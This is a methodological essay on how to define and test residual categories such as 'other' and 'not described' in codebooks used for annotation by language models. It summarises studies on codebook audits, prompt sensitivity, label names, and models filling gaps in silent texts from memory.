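When a codebook defines "other" only as text that does not fit any other category, an annotator has to reject every substantive category before choosing it. No feature of the text counts directly in favor of "other", and its boundary depends on how the other entries are worded. If one of them is worded too loosely, it can take in items that belong in "other". An annotator may also read "does not fit" as "is hard to fit" and put difficult items in "other" even though a category applies. Both mistakes can occur in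 the same codebook, so that "other" loses many of its own items and gains items that belong elsewhere.

In the protest study, an annotator might stretch *violence against other people* to cover the man who set himself on fire, because a person was burned. The same annotator might put a long, confusing report of a street fight under "other", even though its fifth paragraph describes protesters throwing stones at police officers.

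A better entry gives *positive conditions*, which state what must be true of a text for the code to apply. For the pension march, the entry could read:

"*Conduct not described* applies when the report covers a protest that took place but does not describe how the protesters behaved. A remark that the march was peaceful counts as a description. The code does not apply just because two categories both seem to fit."

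This condition is about something missing from the report, which is fine as long as the entry names what is missing. An annotator can check whether the report describes the protesters' behavior. The case of the man who set himself on fire needs a separate condition, such as "the report describes an act that meets the definition of violence but harms neither another person nor property".

### Finding the faulty rule

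Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose auditing a codebook before using it to label the full collection. They tried the audit on two published codebooks. The first, BFRS, sorts short news reports about political violence in Pakistan into twelve event types, including *other*. The second sorts politicians' statements about European Council summits into *credit-claiming*, *credit-sharing*, *blame-shifting* and *descriptive*, the residual category for statements that give nobody credit or blame. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model, as the annotator. For each codebook, they drew one sample to diagnose problems and a second, held-out sample to test revisions to the codebook. They aimed for equal numbers of items per category, as far as the collections allowed.

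The audit starts by screening the categories on precision, recall and F1. The researcher flags the category with the lowest F1 if the 95 percent confidence interval for its difference from the next lowest excludes zero. The researcher also flags the category with the largest gap between precision and recall if the 95 percent interval for that gap excludes zero. In BFRS, *other* had the lowest F1, 0.40, and *government attack on civilians* came next with 0.60. *Government attack on civilians* had the largest gap, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46, so the model seldom used the label but was usually right when it did.

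The researcher then finds which categories the model confuses by tabulating its labels against the reference labels. The diagnosis sample contained 50 reports whose reference label was *other*. The model labeled 21 of them correctly and put 15 under *assassination*, 6 under *terrorism* and 3 under one of the categories for attacks on government forces. Only 39 percent of the model's *other* labels were correct, and the mistakes included 13 reports of riots and 9 of assassinations.

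The numbers don't reveal the cause of each confusion, so a person next reads five of the affected texts, or up to ten if the evidence is mixed, alongside the relevant codebook entries. If the written rule clearly supports the reference label, the model made the mistake. If the rule supports the model's label, or if near-identical texts have different reference labels, the problem is in the reference. If the entry is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory and a clarification would fix it, the problem is in the codebook. If only a new substantive rule could settle the disagreement, Tai and Li leave it to experts on the subject. They revise an entry only when most of the texts reviewed point to the same faulty clause.

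This step mattered for *government attack on civilians*. Several reports described security forces destroying the houses or hideouts of suspected militants. Of six such reports that Tai and Li print side by side, three had the reference label *government attack on civilians* and three had the label for attacks on armed groups. The model gave all six the second label. A rule written to raise the score here would only have helped the model reproduce inconsistent labels, so the researchers left the entry unchanged.

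The codebook was at fault in the case of *other*. The entry covered incidents that are "not easily categorized", a phrase that describes the annotator's difficulty more than the event. It also covered events outside the other categories, but listed only five of the eleven. The list omitted *riot*, which may have made the model more likely to label riots as *other*. The definition of *assassination* required a deliberately targeted victim, but a later clarification extended the label to any body found with bullet wounds or marks of torture. An unexplained killing could therefore count as an assassination even if the report gave no sign that the victim had been targeted.

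### What the revisions changed

Tai and Li revised three entries across the two codebooks, shown here in paraphrase.

| Entry | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| *Other* | Incidents that are hard to categorize, such as injuries from unexploded ordnance or violence from an unclear source; events outside the other categories | Use only if the report gives too little information about attacker and target to assign a category, or if the event lies outside every category. Never a default when a category plausibly applies |
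| *Assassination* | Deliberate killing of a targeted person; also any body found with bullet wounds or marks of torture | A body with such marks counts only if the report shows that the victim was singled out, for example by an attack at home. Otherwise, *other* |
| *Descriptive* | No credit or blame; includes statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something | A "must" or "should" statement is *descriptive* only if it credits no specific actor. Credit to the speaker's own government is *credit-claiming*; credit to the EU or its partners is *credit-sharing* |

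The new *other* entry also contains near misses. If unidentified militants bomb a police post, the kinds of attacker and target are clear, so the report belongs under guerrilla attacks. A clash between two groups counts as a riot even if it has nothing to do with politics. The entry's remaining weakness is that it gives the same code to reports that leave out the needed information and to events that fit no category. A researcher who needs to tell them apart could use a separate code for each.

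On the 1,045 held-out BFRS reports, the F1 of *other* rose from 0.429 to 0.487 after the edit to its own entry, and to 0.535 after the entry for *assassination* was also edited. The 95 percent interval for the total gain is 0.031 to 0.185. The F1 of *riot* rose from 0.725 to 0.771 although its entry had not changed, presumably because the model mislabeled fewer riots as *other*. The F1 of *assassination* rose from 0.746 to 0.779, which could be due to chance.

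Even with these gains, the model missed 47 of the 100 held-out *other* reports, and 46 percent of its *other* labels were wrong. Macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all twelve categories, rose only from 0.731 to 0.734, partly because recall for *government attack on civilians* dropped from 0.33 to 0.26.

The trouble with *other* continued when Tai and Li put the whole codebook in the prompt, and its F1 on the diagnosis sample was even lower, at 0.35. Before that, a search step had given the model at most nine of the twelve entries for each report, which was one possible explanation for the trouble, because the model had to rule out the eleven other categories without seeing all their entries.

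Training a model on labeled examples did not solve the problem either. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, had trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on thousands of labeled BFRS reports. Tai and Li scored it on their diagnosis sample. Its macro F1 was 0.787, compared with 0.753 for Llama with the revised codebook, but it correctly labeled only 8 of the 50 *other* reports, while Llama correctly labeled 31. A likely reason is that unexplained bodies and injuries from old shells have little in common for a model to learn.

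The model used the *descriptive* label too often. In the diagnosis sample, it recognized 41 of the 50 *descriptive* statements, but it also gave the label to 29 statements that assigned someone credit or blame. This happened because two rules conflicted. The *descriptive* entry included wishes about what Europe "must" or "should" do, while the general guidance said that a statement about the future can also claim credit. Suppose a prime minister says, "Thanks to our proposal, Europe should have a common fund by next year." The word "should" suggests *descriptive*, but "thanks to our proposal" suggests *credit-claiming*. The revision classifies such statements by who receives the credit, regardless of tense.

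On the 321 held-out statements, macro F1 rose from 0.651 to 0.679. *Credit-sharing* improved most, with an F1 of 0.653 after a gain of 0.064. *Credit-claiming* gained 0.039 and *blame-shifting* 0.029, while *descriptive* lost 0.018 and ended at 0.605. Tai and Li regard this small loss as an expected trade-off of narrowing the residual category.

When a revised codebook lowers recall for one category, the number of added errors depends on how common that category is. *Descriptive* statements made up about 31 percent of the held-out sample but 60.5 percent of the full collection. The revision lowered recall for *descriptive* from 0.67 to 0.59, so among 1,000 typical statements the model would mislabel about 48 more of the 605 *descriptive* ones. Recall in the other categories rose by at most 11 percentage points, which would correct no more than 43 of the remaining 395. The revised codebook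 would therefore produce slightly fewer correct labels in the full collection, although a difference this small could easily be sampling error. It may still be the better codebook for comparing credit-claiming with credit-sharing. A researcher who has tested a revision on a balanced sample should recalculate the result for the proportions expected in the real data before adopting it.

The held-out sample also has to be large enough to show an effect. Tai and Li's rule of thumb is that if the targeted error affects a proportion *p* of a category's items, the sample needs about 8/*p* items from that category. For an error that affects 8 percent of the items, that is about 100. This is a minimum, because the rule assumes that the revision fixes those errors and introduces no new ones.

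### Edits that help one model and hurt another

Tai and Li repeated the work with a second language model, Gemma-4-31B. On BFRS, Gemma made errors at the same boundary, and all nine *other* reports that it labeled as assassinations were among the 15 that Llama had mislabeled in the same way. The edit to *other* also helped Gemma, raising its held-out F1 from 0.456 to 0.508 for *other* and from 0.760 to 0.832 for *riot*. The edit to *assassination*, which had helped Llama, added almost nothing for Gemma.

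The edit to *descriptive* in the credit-claiming codebook was less successful, leaving Gemma's held-out macro F1 almost unchanged (0.658 before, 0.654 after). Gemma's main difficulty was with statements of joint credit, such as a minister praising both the government and the EU for the same agreement, which it tended to label *credit-claiming*. Tai and Li wrote a rule that such statements are *credit-sharing*, and Gemma's F1 for that category rose by 0.044. For Llama, the same rule lowered F1 by 0.029 on *credit-sharing* and by 0.054 on *credit-claiming*, because Llama applied it too broadly.

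Tai and Li attribute the contrast to the kind of gap in each codebook. The error in the BFRS codebook was easy to trace to one sentence. The credit-claiming codebook never states what counts as giving credit, and the two models used different criteria.

Human coders have the same trouble. The codebook's author reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 among coders who had been through several rounds of training, but Tai and Li note that independent coders working from the published text reached only about 0.43. The published text evidently left out much of what made the original coding reliable.

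A researcher who switches models should retest the codebook entry for the residual category. An edit to that entry is more likely to keep working with the new model if it fixes a visible contradiction or omission than if it counteracts a tendency of the old model.

### Why a higher F1 is not proof of better measurement

F1 measures agreement with the reference labels, so a codebook can score higher by reproducing mistakes in those labels. If the people who labeled the protest reports had chosen *no violence* whenever a report didn't mention violence, a researcher could raise the model's F1 by writing the same rule into the codebook. F1 would improve on held-out reports too, because the same people labeled them, but the model's labels would be less valid.

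Tai and Li interpret their gains cautiously. They take a higher held-out F1 to mean only that the new wording makes it easier for that particular model to match the existing labels. They suggest a stronger test, in which people who did not write the codebook apply both versions independently. If those people agree more often under the new version, the wording is clearer for humans as well. That agreement would be evidence of reliability, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether the rule fits the concept, because no later statistical correction can repair a definition that omits part of the concept.

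### Definitions and label names

A model can often guess a category's meaning from its name, so it may not apply even a carefully written entry. To see how much the names mattered, Tai and Li replaced them with codes such as "L001" and left the entries unchanged. With the original entry, the F1 of *other* on the diagnosis sample fell from 0.404 to 0.235. The everyday meaning of "other" had been making up for a poor definition. After both edits, the F1 without the name was 0.416, about the same as the original entry's score with the name.

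Halterman and Keith had earlier devised seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook. Four of them need no reference labels. They check whether the model

1. returns only labels that exist,
2. can name the category when given its definition word for word,
3. can do the same for the codebook's own examples, and
4. keeps its labels when the entries appear in a different order.

Three of the four models in the study did well on the first three checks, but all four changed some labels when the order changed.

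One of the tests that need reference labels is especially relevant to residual categories. Halterman and Keith added a note to a category's entry saying that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. They tested the four combinations of including or omitting each addition. The model should drop the category only when both are present, and it passes only if it gets all four combinations right. This catches models that ignore the note or react to any mention of elephants. Both models tested this way did poorly. Rules that lead to a residual code often have the same form ("a body with bullet wounds does not count unless..."). If a model ignores the exception, it leaves the item in the substantive category instead of moving it to the residual one.

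Of the other two tests, one replaced the category names with neutral ones and the other swapped the names among the definitions. Performance fell in both. In one comparison, Mistral-7B scored higher when its prompt contained only the names than when it also contained the definitions. The researchers' reading of the output also suggested that the model relied on the names more than the definitions. It labeled a passage about school funding as support for welfare, although that category's entry excluded education, and it labeled a demonstration as a rally after the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence. These were small models from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the tests are still easy to run on any model.

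*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on political event coding, where the annotator records what one named actor did to another. The rules make fine distinctions that category names alone don't convey. If a dissident announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the label is *threaten*. If he carries it out, the label is *protest*, and if he ends it after negotiations, the label is *yield*.

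Averaged over four models, macro F1 rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases added. When He and colleagues replaced the names with neutral ones, the models kept much of their performance, so the definitions were helping. When the researchers instead swapped the names between definitions, F1 fell to about 0.1. For instance, a model still labeled a North Korean threat *threaten*, although the definition of a threat now had the name *aid*.

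This result suggests, but doesn't quite prove, that names override definitions. He and colleagues point out that the prompts still used some original names in the instructions and examples, so a model had conflicting guidance however it interpreted them. The study also gives no direct evidence on how current large models handle "other", because its models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and its 15 categories included no residual code.

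It is still sensible to choose a name whose ordinary meaning matches the rule. An annotator may use a code named "unclear" for anything difficult, and "other" is a poor name for reports that leave out the relevant facts. "Conduct not described" is harder to misread, even for a model that makes little use of the entry.

### Order, format and phrasing

Labels can also change when the rules stay the same. He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their most detailed codebook and reran 312 items. On average, 21.2 percent of the labels changed. Accuracy stayed almost the same (0.619 before, 0.625 after), so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. The residual code usually comes last, and moving it to the top for a test run is an easy way to check whether its position affects how often a model chooses it.

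Studies seem to disagree about how much format and phrasing matter. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested four models, including GPT 5.4, on three codebooks from experimental economics. They varied headings and bullet points, removed the opening lines about the task and the model's role, and paraphrased the instructions by translating them into another language and back. When the prompt included the full codebook, format had almost no reliable effect on accuracy, and paraphrasing changed accuracy by less than one percentage point if the prompt contained no worked examples. With one-line category descriptions, effects were more common, especially for the smallest model, but they had no consistent direction.

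Content mattered far more. On a task that involved judging how many steps ahead a player in an experiment was thinking, replacing the one-line descriptions with the full codebook raised GPT 5.4's accuracy from 47 to 81 percent. On a task about recognizing promises, the codebook's text alone barely improved accuracy, but adding its 21 worked examples raised it from 74 to 88 percent. Letting the model reason at length did not make up for missing rules, and it worsened results on the task that gained most from the full codebook.

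McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, compared six open-weight models on four political science tasks. Telling the model that it was an expert political scientist, or asking it to think step by step, could help or hurt, depending on the model and the task. They also cite an earlier experiment by Atreja and colleagues in which minor changes to a prompt caused large shifts in how often each label appeared.

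The disagreement comes partly from the models and the amount of guidance, as Çelebi and Penczynski argue, and partly from what each study counted. They tested whether one version of a prompt produced correct labels more often than another. If a new format corrected 30 labels and made 30 correct ones wrong, their test would show no difference, although 60 labels had changed. They also scored only messages on which two human annotators had agreed, which left out many of the borderline cases where wording was most likely to matter.

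Accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate a residual code, so a researcher can also run two or three versions of the prompt on the same items and compare how many items receive the code and which ones. The original prompt needs a second run too, because some labels change even when the prompt stays the same. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8 to 12 percent of labels varied across repeated runs. If rewording the prompt changes no more labels than rerunning it does, the wording is probably not the cause of the changes.

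Small changes in wording probably have the most effect on a one-line residual entry, because it is a badly specified part of an otherwise detailed codebook. Researchers may also be tempted to keep rewording the entry until the results look right. McLaren and colleagues recommend freezing the instructions before comparing models, and using a separate held-out sample if the researcher has revised the prompt along the way. Revision time is better spent on the entry's content (its conditions and near misses) than on its heading.

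### Codebooks that models write

Some researchers now let a language model write the codebook as well as apply it. In the interview study by Tamme and colleagues, eight models each read 15 interviews on each of six themes and wrote a separate codebook for each theme, producing 48 codebooks in total. The models were told that a residual code named OTHER_RELEVANT already existed and that they could not add another "miscellaneous", "other" or "general" code. They were also warned that a code broad enough to absorb most of the material was a defect.

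The instructions reserved the code for relevant content that fit no other category, and irrelevant passages were to get an empty list. This distinguished passages that the codebook didn't cover from passages to which the question didn't apply. A fixed code also makes the codebooks easier to compare. If each model had invented its own catch-all, one might have covered small talk and another half-relevant complaints.

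A residual code was needed more than usual because the models had to base every category on those 15 interviews, while some themes had more than 150 interviews. Any topic that first came up in a later interview had to go into the residual code. The amount of leftover material could also differ between codebooks, because GPT-4.1 wrote 15 substantive codes per theme on average and DeepSeek v4-pro wrote 25.

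Tamme and colleagues do not report how often the models used OTHER_RELEVANT, but their figures set an upper limit for part of the study. In that part, all eight models applied one shared codebook per theme, written by Claude Opus 4.8. The most common code in each theme accounted for between 9.4 and 16.4 percent of all assigned codes. These totals include OTHER_RELEVANT, so its share cannot have been higher than that of the most common code. The limit applies to the eight models combined, and a single model may have used OTHER_RELEVANT more. The published figures give no limit for the codebooks that the other models wrote themselves.

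The missing count makes the study's coverage figures hard to interpret. When the models applied their own codebooks, between 61 and 75 percent of passages received at least one code, and a passage with only OTHER_RELEVANT counted as covered. If coverage is 70 percent, the substantive codes might fit 69 percent of the passages or only 50 percent. In the second case, the codebook probably lacks categories needed for the interviews. Researchers can distinguish these cases by reporting the share of items with a substantive code, with only the residual code, and with neither.

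## When the text gives no answer and the model supplies one

Even when the codebook has a well-written entry for *conduct not described*, a language model may supply an answer that the text doesn't give. It may record *no violence* for the pension march because most marches are peaceful, or because its training data included other coverage of the same march. A label based on that other coverage may be right about what happened even though the text doesn't support it, which makes the error hard to catch.

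### True of the world, supported by the text

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) distinguish between whether a label is true of the person the text names and whether the text supports the label. They call the second *evidential validity*. Content analysts usually define a variable by what a document expresses, so most codebooks require only evidential validity.

The table shows both questions applied to a codebook for recording the occupation stated or implied in a text. The text is about someone called Sheryl Crow, which is also the name of a well-known American singer.

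| | True of the singer | Not true of the singer |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the text** | The text mentions her concerts, and the label is "entertainment" | The text describes a plumber, and the label is "skilled trade". This is valid, and the plumber may simply share the name |
| **Not supported by the text** | The text mentions only her garden, and the label is "entertainment" | The text mentions only her garden, and the label is "politics" |

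Wang and Song call the bottom-left case a *memory shortcut*. The usual checks often miss it. A reference database confirms the label, and human coders who recognize the singer may make the same assumption. A random validation sample usually contains few texts that name a famous person and say almost nothing about them.

These labels can still distort a result. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often short news items state the occupation of the people they name. Of 1,000 items, 200 do, and 300 of the other 800 name somebody famous. If the model supplies an occupation from its training data for 17 percent of those 300, it adds 51 labels, and the measured share rises from 20 to 25 percent. If most of the famous people are men, items about men will also appear to state occupations more often than items about women, even if the writers treated both alike. A researcher who wants people's real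 occupations would do better to look them up, because a lookup doesn't depend on whose occupations the model can supply.

### An experiment with famous names

Wang and Song wrote short texts whose correct labels they controlled. They started from the 1,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles about people, dropped five that were not about real individuals, and took details of the remaining 995 people from the database Wikidata. They gave each famous name up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and one invented name matched on region and gender. They put all the names in a group into identical texts, so they could attribute any consistent difference in the labels to the name.

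Some texts contradicted the famous person's details, either openly ("a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg, Canada") or through hints such as a birth year and a habit of fixing leaking pipes. Others gave no information on these details and reported only, for example, that the person had joined a community choir. The models were instructed to label occupation, age bracket, country of residence and gender using "only information that the text states or clearly implies", and to choose "cannot_determine" if that was not enough.

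In tests in October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognized between 93 and 99 percent of the famous people when asked about the names directly. But none of the models chose the remembered label when the text contradicted it. When the text only hinted at an occupation, Claude got about 6 percent wrong, but those errors did not lean toward the famous person's real occupation.

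On the silent texts, Claude and Gemini answered "cannot_determine" for occupation, age and country every time. Luna supplied the famous person's occupation in 17.0 percent of cases, their age bracket in 14.9 percent and their country in 6.8 percent. It never did so for invented names, so these figures are also the percentage-point differences between famous and invented names. Sharing only a first name or a surname with a famous person had no effect, and a one-edit change to the name cut the rate to about 1 percent. In one silent text, Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. Luna chose "entertainment" with the explanation that "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer", although the text does not identify her as one.

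Luna gave 359 specific labels for occupation, age or country on texts about famous people that did not give the answer. Of these, 354 (98.6 percent) matched Wikidata. All 359 were wrong under the codebook, but a researcher who checked them against outside facts would have found almost all of them correct.

The rate depended on how lasting a person's fame was. For occupation, it was 30.7 percent for people who drew steady attention all year and 7.3 percent for those whose page views came mostly in a single month. The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because Wang and Song explored 300 of the name groups and fixed their predictions before testing them on the other 695. In that second set, the effect on occupation was 16.3 points.

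### Gender and ratings

All three models often inferred gender from a name, including invented names. When the text didn't state a person's gender, Luna abstained 68 percent of the time, Claude 86 percent and Gemini 93 percent. Wang and Song count all the gender labels the models gave in these cases as unsupported, but leave gender out of their main measure because the inference comes from a name's ordinary associations and doesn't require memory of a particular person.

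This is the most debatable part of their answer key. The instructions allowed whatever the text "clearly implies", and many readers would say that "Sheryl" implies a woman. A codebook that asks for gender should state whether a first name counts as evidence, because otherwise two careful annotators can disagree about thousands of items.

In another part of the study, the models rated job applicants from 1 to 10 for a senior leadership role, "based only on the note". Some notes mentioned only hobbies, and the rating had no residual option. Claude gave nearly everyone a 5, Gemini averaged 1.08, and Luna averaged 4.70. Averaging these ratings across models would combine three different conventions for "no information".

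A famous name raised Gemini's ratings of such applicants by 0.28 points, although Gemini had never filled in an occupation, age or country from memory. A model that passes a test on categories can therefore still let a famous name affect its ratings. Luna's ratings rose by 0.22 points, but the effect was not statistically significant in the held-out groups after correction for multiple tests. Luna also rated applicants 0.19 points higher when the note added that they had once briefly met a famous person at an airport.

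### Threats, rewards and safeguards

Wang and Song then added single sentences to the annotation instructions. In one, they warned that experts would check the labels and that "annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project". In another, they promised a bonus for every specific label, and in a third they told the model to work as fast as possible. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between Luna's rates of remembered labels for famous and invented names on silent texts.

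| Instructions | Occupation | Age bracket | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Plus time pressure | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Plus threat of removal | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Plus bonus for specific labels | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| Plus reminder about shared names | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard, with names masked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rewarding specific labels predictably produces more of them. The threat is more worrying because researchers add similar sentences to make annotators careful. If a prompt demands accuracy without defining it, "accurate" could mean faithful to the text or true of the world, and the labels Luna supplied from memory were nearly always true of the world. The threat also cut Luna's abstention rate on gender from 68 to 50 percent. Claude and Gemini stayed at or below 0.1 points for occupation, age and country under all of these instructions.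 Wang and Song recommend that a prompt define accuracy as fidelity to the text and attach no penalty to abstaining.

The last two rows of the table are safeguards. The reminder is a short warning that the person in the text may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. Masking replaces each name with a placeholder before the model reads the text. Both safeguards removed all the remembered labels, and accuracy on occupation, age and country stayed at 99 percent or above when the text stated those facts.

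The reminder lowered Luna's gender accuracy from 85.9 to 77.7 percent on texts that revealed gender through pronouns. Abstention rose from 8.0 to 11.2 percent, which explains only part of the drop. Masking the name raised gender accuracy on these texts to 100 percent for all three models, presumably because they could no longer rely on the name instead of the pronouns.

Masking has other drawbacks. The software has to find every name, and some studies need the names. In the protest study, masking the name of a police unit could remove the only sign that the people the marchers hit were officers. A well-known person may remain recognizable from the rest of a long article.

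A researcher can also label each item twice, with and without names, and look at the items where the labels differ. For Luna, the labels differed on 12.5 percent of items, and using the label made without names for those items raised overall accuracy from 96.5 to 99.9 percent. Labeling twice doubles the number of model calls, so it makes most sense on a sample, to test whether names influence the labels at all.

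### How far the result reaches

Only one of the three models supplied remembered facts. The study shows that a current commercial model can do this under clear instructions, but it doesn't establish a typical rate for models in general. Claude and Gemini did not do so for any of the 995 famous people, so their true rate on this particular task is probably below about 0.3 percent per question.

Those zeros also depend on the prompt, which offered a residual option and explained when to use it. They are not evidence that a codebook without such an option would produce the same result.

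The texts were one or two sentences long and contained almost no clues. Real articles are longer, and it's hard to predict how that would affect the results. They state more facts, which leaves fewer questions unanswered, but they also contain more weak clues that a model could over-interpret as an answer.

Wang and Song's finding concerns famous people, so it matters less for restaurant reviews, which name few of them, than for political news, which mostly names famous people. It may also apply to events and organizations, which appear in models' training text but which Wang and Song did not test. Suppose the protest study includes a report filed from Washington on the morning of January 6, 2021, which says only that a crowd was gathering to hear a speech. The correct label is *conduct not described*, but a model trained on accounts of that afternoon's storming of the Capitol could record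 violence.

### "Not reported" in medical data extraction

In a systematic review, medical researchers collect all the studies on a question and copy the same details from each one into a table. Many studies leave some details out, so the correct entry is often "not reported". The standard tool for judging whether a trial's methods could have biased its results also allows for missing information. Each of the tool's questions offers the answers "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information" (*ROBoto2*, 2025).

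Human reviewers also fill gaps in a text. When they assess a trial, they ask whether the staff who enrolled patients could have known which treatment the next patient would get. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* quotes a published review of a trial whose report mentioned no precaution against this. The reviewers relied on the team's reputation, much as Luna relied on a singer's. They assumed that a precaution had been taken, because the study was run by an experienced investigator and trial network who had probably left out the details to save words.

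Older language models often supplied an answer when the text gave none. *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* applied 11 questions to each of 33 papers, and human reviewers found no answer in the text for 26 percent of the 363 question-paper pairs. The research tool Elicit returned an answer for all but one of the 363 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo returned an answer for more than half of the pairs where the reviewers had found none, or 15 percent of all pairs.

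Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, found false data in 5.2 percent of GPT-4o's answers, and more often when a paper did not report the detail requested. Two runs agreed on 98.2 percent of the reported details but only 77.2 percent of the unreported ones, so rerunning a model can expose invented answers that vary between runs. Jensen and colleagues tried to prevent invented answers by first asking whether a study had collected the data and then asking for details if it had, but GPT-4o still invented some. They put both questions in the same prompt, so they did not test asking them in separate calls.

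Instead of inventing an answer, models sometimes confuse silence with an inapplicable question, in the protest study's terms. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025), 16 models checked 150 trial reports against a standard list of details that such reports should contain. The best F1 for details that a report omitted or described inadequately was 0.385, compared with 0.887 for details it reported properly. A frequent mistake was to label an omission "not applicable". A model would write that "the article does not mention any important changes to the methods" and conclude that the question did not apply, although the checklist treats that silence as a fault in the report.

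The output format probably made the scores worse. The models listed only the details that were missing, inadequate or not applicable, and the researchers counted everything else as properly reported. They therefore counted any gap that a model overlooked as "compliant".

Newer models still have trouble distinguishing a fact the text denies from one it doesn't mention. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) used two versions of GPT-5.4 to extract 17 facts from hospital discharge summaries, such as whether the patient was in shock. The answer was "yes" if the summary affirmed the fact, "no" if it explicitly denied it, and "not_documented" if it did neither. Murin worded the prompt three ways and compared the answers.

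When the smaller model annotated 6,500 summaries under two prompts, its answers disagreed 24,523 times. Of these disagreements, 68.6 percent were between "no" and "not_documented", 29.4 percent were between "yes" and "not_documented", and 1.9 percent were between "yes" and "no". Merging "no" with "not_documented" raised the median kappa between prompts from 0.69 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.68 to 0.91 for the larger one. Researchers can merge the two labels if they only need to know whether a summary affirms something. In the protest study, merging them would combine reports of peaceful marches with reports that don't describe the marchers' conduct.

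The figures show where a prompt's wording affects the answer, but not which prompt was right, because Murin measured agreement rather than accuracy. One of the prompts kept producing "no" where the other two produced "not_documented", for example on cognitive impairment. After the larger model rewrote that prompt twice, such systematic disagreements fell from 547 to 75 on a development set of 150 summaries.

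Other studies found that models omit information that is in the text more often than they invent values. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three models from 2024 and classified 91.4 percent of their errors as missing or incorrect values and only a small share as fabricated. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* also reports more omissions than inventions among commercial models. These results do not contradict the others, because a model can invent a value only where the text has none. If a study asks mostly for details that every paper reports, inventions will be rare however the model handles missing details.

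The same problem affects the figures for more recent models. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) found that both models were fully correct on 82 percent of 384 details, but they counted a correct "not reported" as a success and give no separate rate for unreported details. In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data from breast cancer*, Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely found a value in 21 of 864 cases (2.4 percent), but the 864 include cases where the report did state the value.

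*When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports a much higher figure on a different task. It removed the correct option from medical questions and offered "insufficient information" instead. GPT-5 chose one of the remaining wrong options about 81 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, the model that abstained most, did so in only 38 percent of cases. This task resembles a codebook with a missing category more than a text that gives no answer, because the question may contain all the relevant facts and "insufficient information" is an odd label for a missing correct option.

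For models released in 2026, the clearest rates on texts that give no answer are still Wang and Song's, which range from zero to 17 percent depending on the model and the question. Because the rates vary so much, researchers have to measure the rate for their own codebook and model.

### Building silent test items

A silent test item is a text whose correct label under the codebook is known to be "not stated". Researchers can collect such texts or make them. Collected texts read naturally but may all be short or dull. To make one, a researcher takes a report with a clear label and deletes every passage that supports that label. It is easy to miss some of the evidence. For example, after the researcher deletes a sentence about stone-throwing, the headline may still mention "clashes", or a later paragraph may refer to "the injured officers". Two people who did not edit the text should read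 it and confirm that it supports no substantive category in the codebook.

The items should also vary in the clues a model could use to fill in a missing answer. Wang and Song's models could use names, but a model can also use indirect clues. In *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, a model had to determine from hospital records whether patients had been confined to bed for more than 72 hours. When the records lacked this information, the model inferred bed rest from notes about a raised leg and a dressing. The protest study could do this with several versions of one report.

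| Version of the report | Correct label | What a different label suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Two thousand people marched for higher pensions | *Conduct not described* | *No violence*: the model assumes that protests are peaceful |
| The same, with riot police waiting in the side streets | *Conduct not described* | A violence label: the model treats an indirect clue as evidence |
| The same, with the place and date of a real protest that turned violent | *Conduct not described* | A violence label: the model may remember the event |
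| The same, with a sentence saying that the march was peaceful | *No violence* | *Conduct not described*: the model overuses the residual code |

The version with a real place and date needs a counterpart that is identical except for an invented place and date. If the model records violence only for the real event, memory is the likely cause. The last version tests for the opposite error. Without it, a model that always answered "not described" would get a perfect score.

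The researcher should write the answer key before running the model and base it only on the text and the codebook. To write the key, the researcher has to decide what counts as implied, such as whether "a festive march" describes conduct. The test should use exactly the prompt planned for the full collection, since adding one sentence about accuracy to the prompt changed Luna's results considerably.

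Scoring should count different kinds of failure separately. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) call it an omission when the model leaves out a value that the text contains, and a hallucination when the model supplies a value that the text lacks. They also distinguish a field that the model explicitly marked as empty from one that is missing from its output. An unrelated benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), treats an empty field and a missing one as the same. Keeping them separate is safer in a coding study.

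Testing a model on more silent items, those whose text gives no answer, puts a tighter limit on how often it might supply one. If the model fills in none of *n* silent items, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its true rate is roughly 3/*n*, or 10 percent for 30 items and 1 percent for 300. Even a low rate can matter when many texts are silent. Suppose that, of 1,000 reports, 600 don't say whether violence occurred and 40 describe it. A model that records violence for 3 percent of the silent reports adds 18 false cases to the 40 real ones. The pilot should include silent items alongside ordinary ones.

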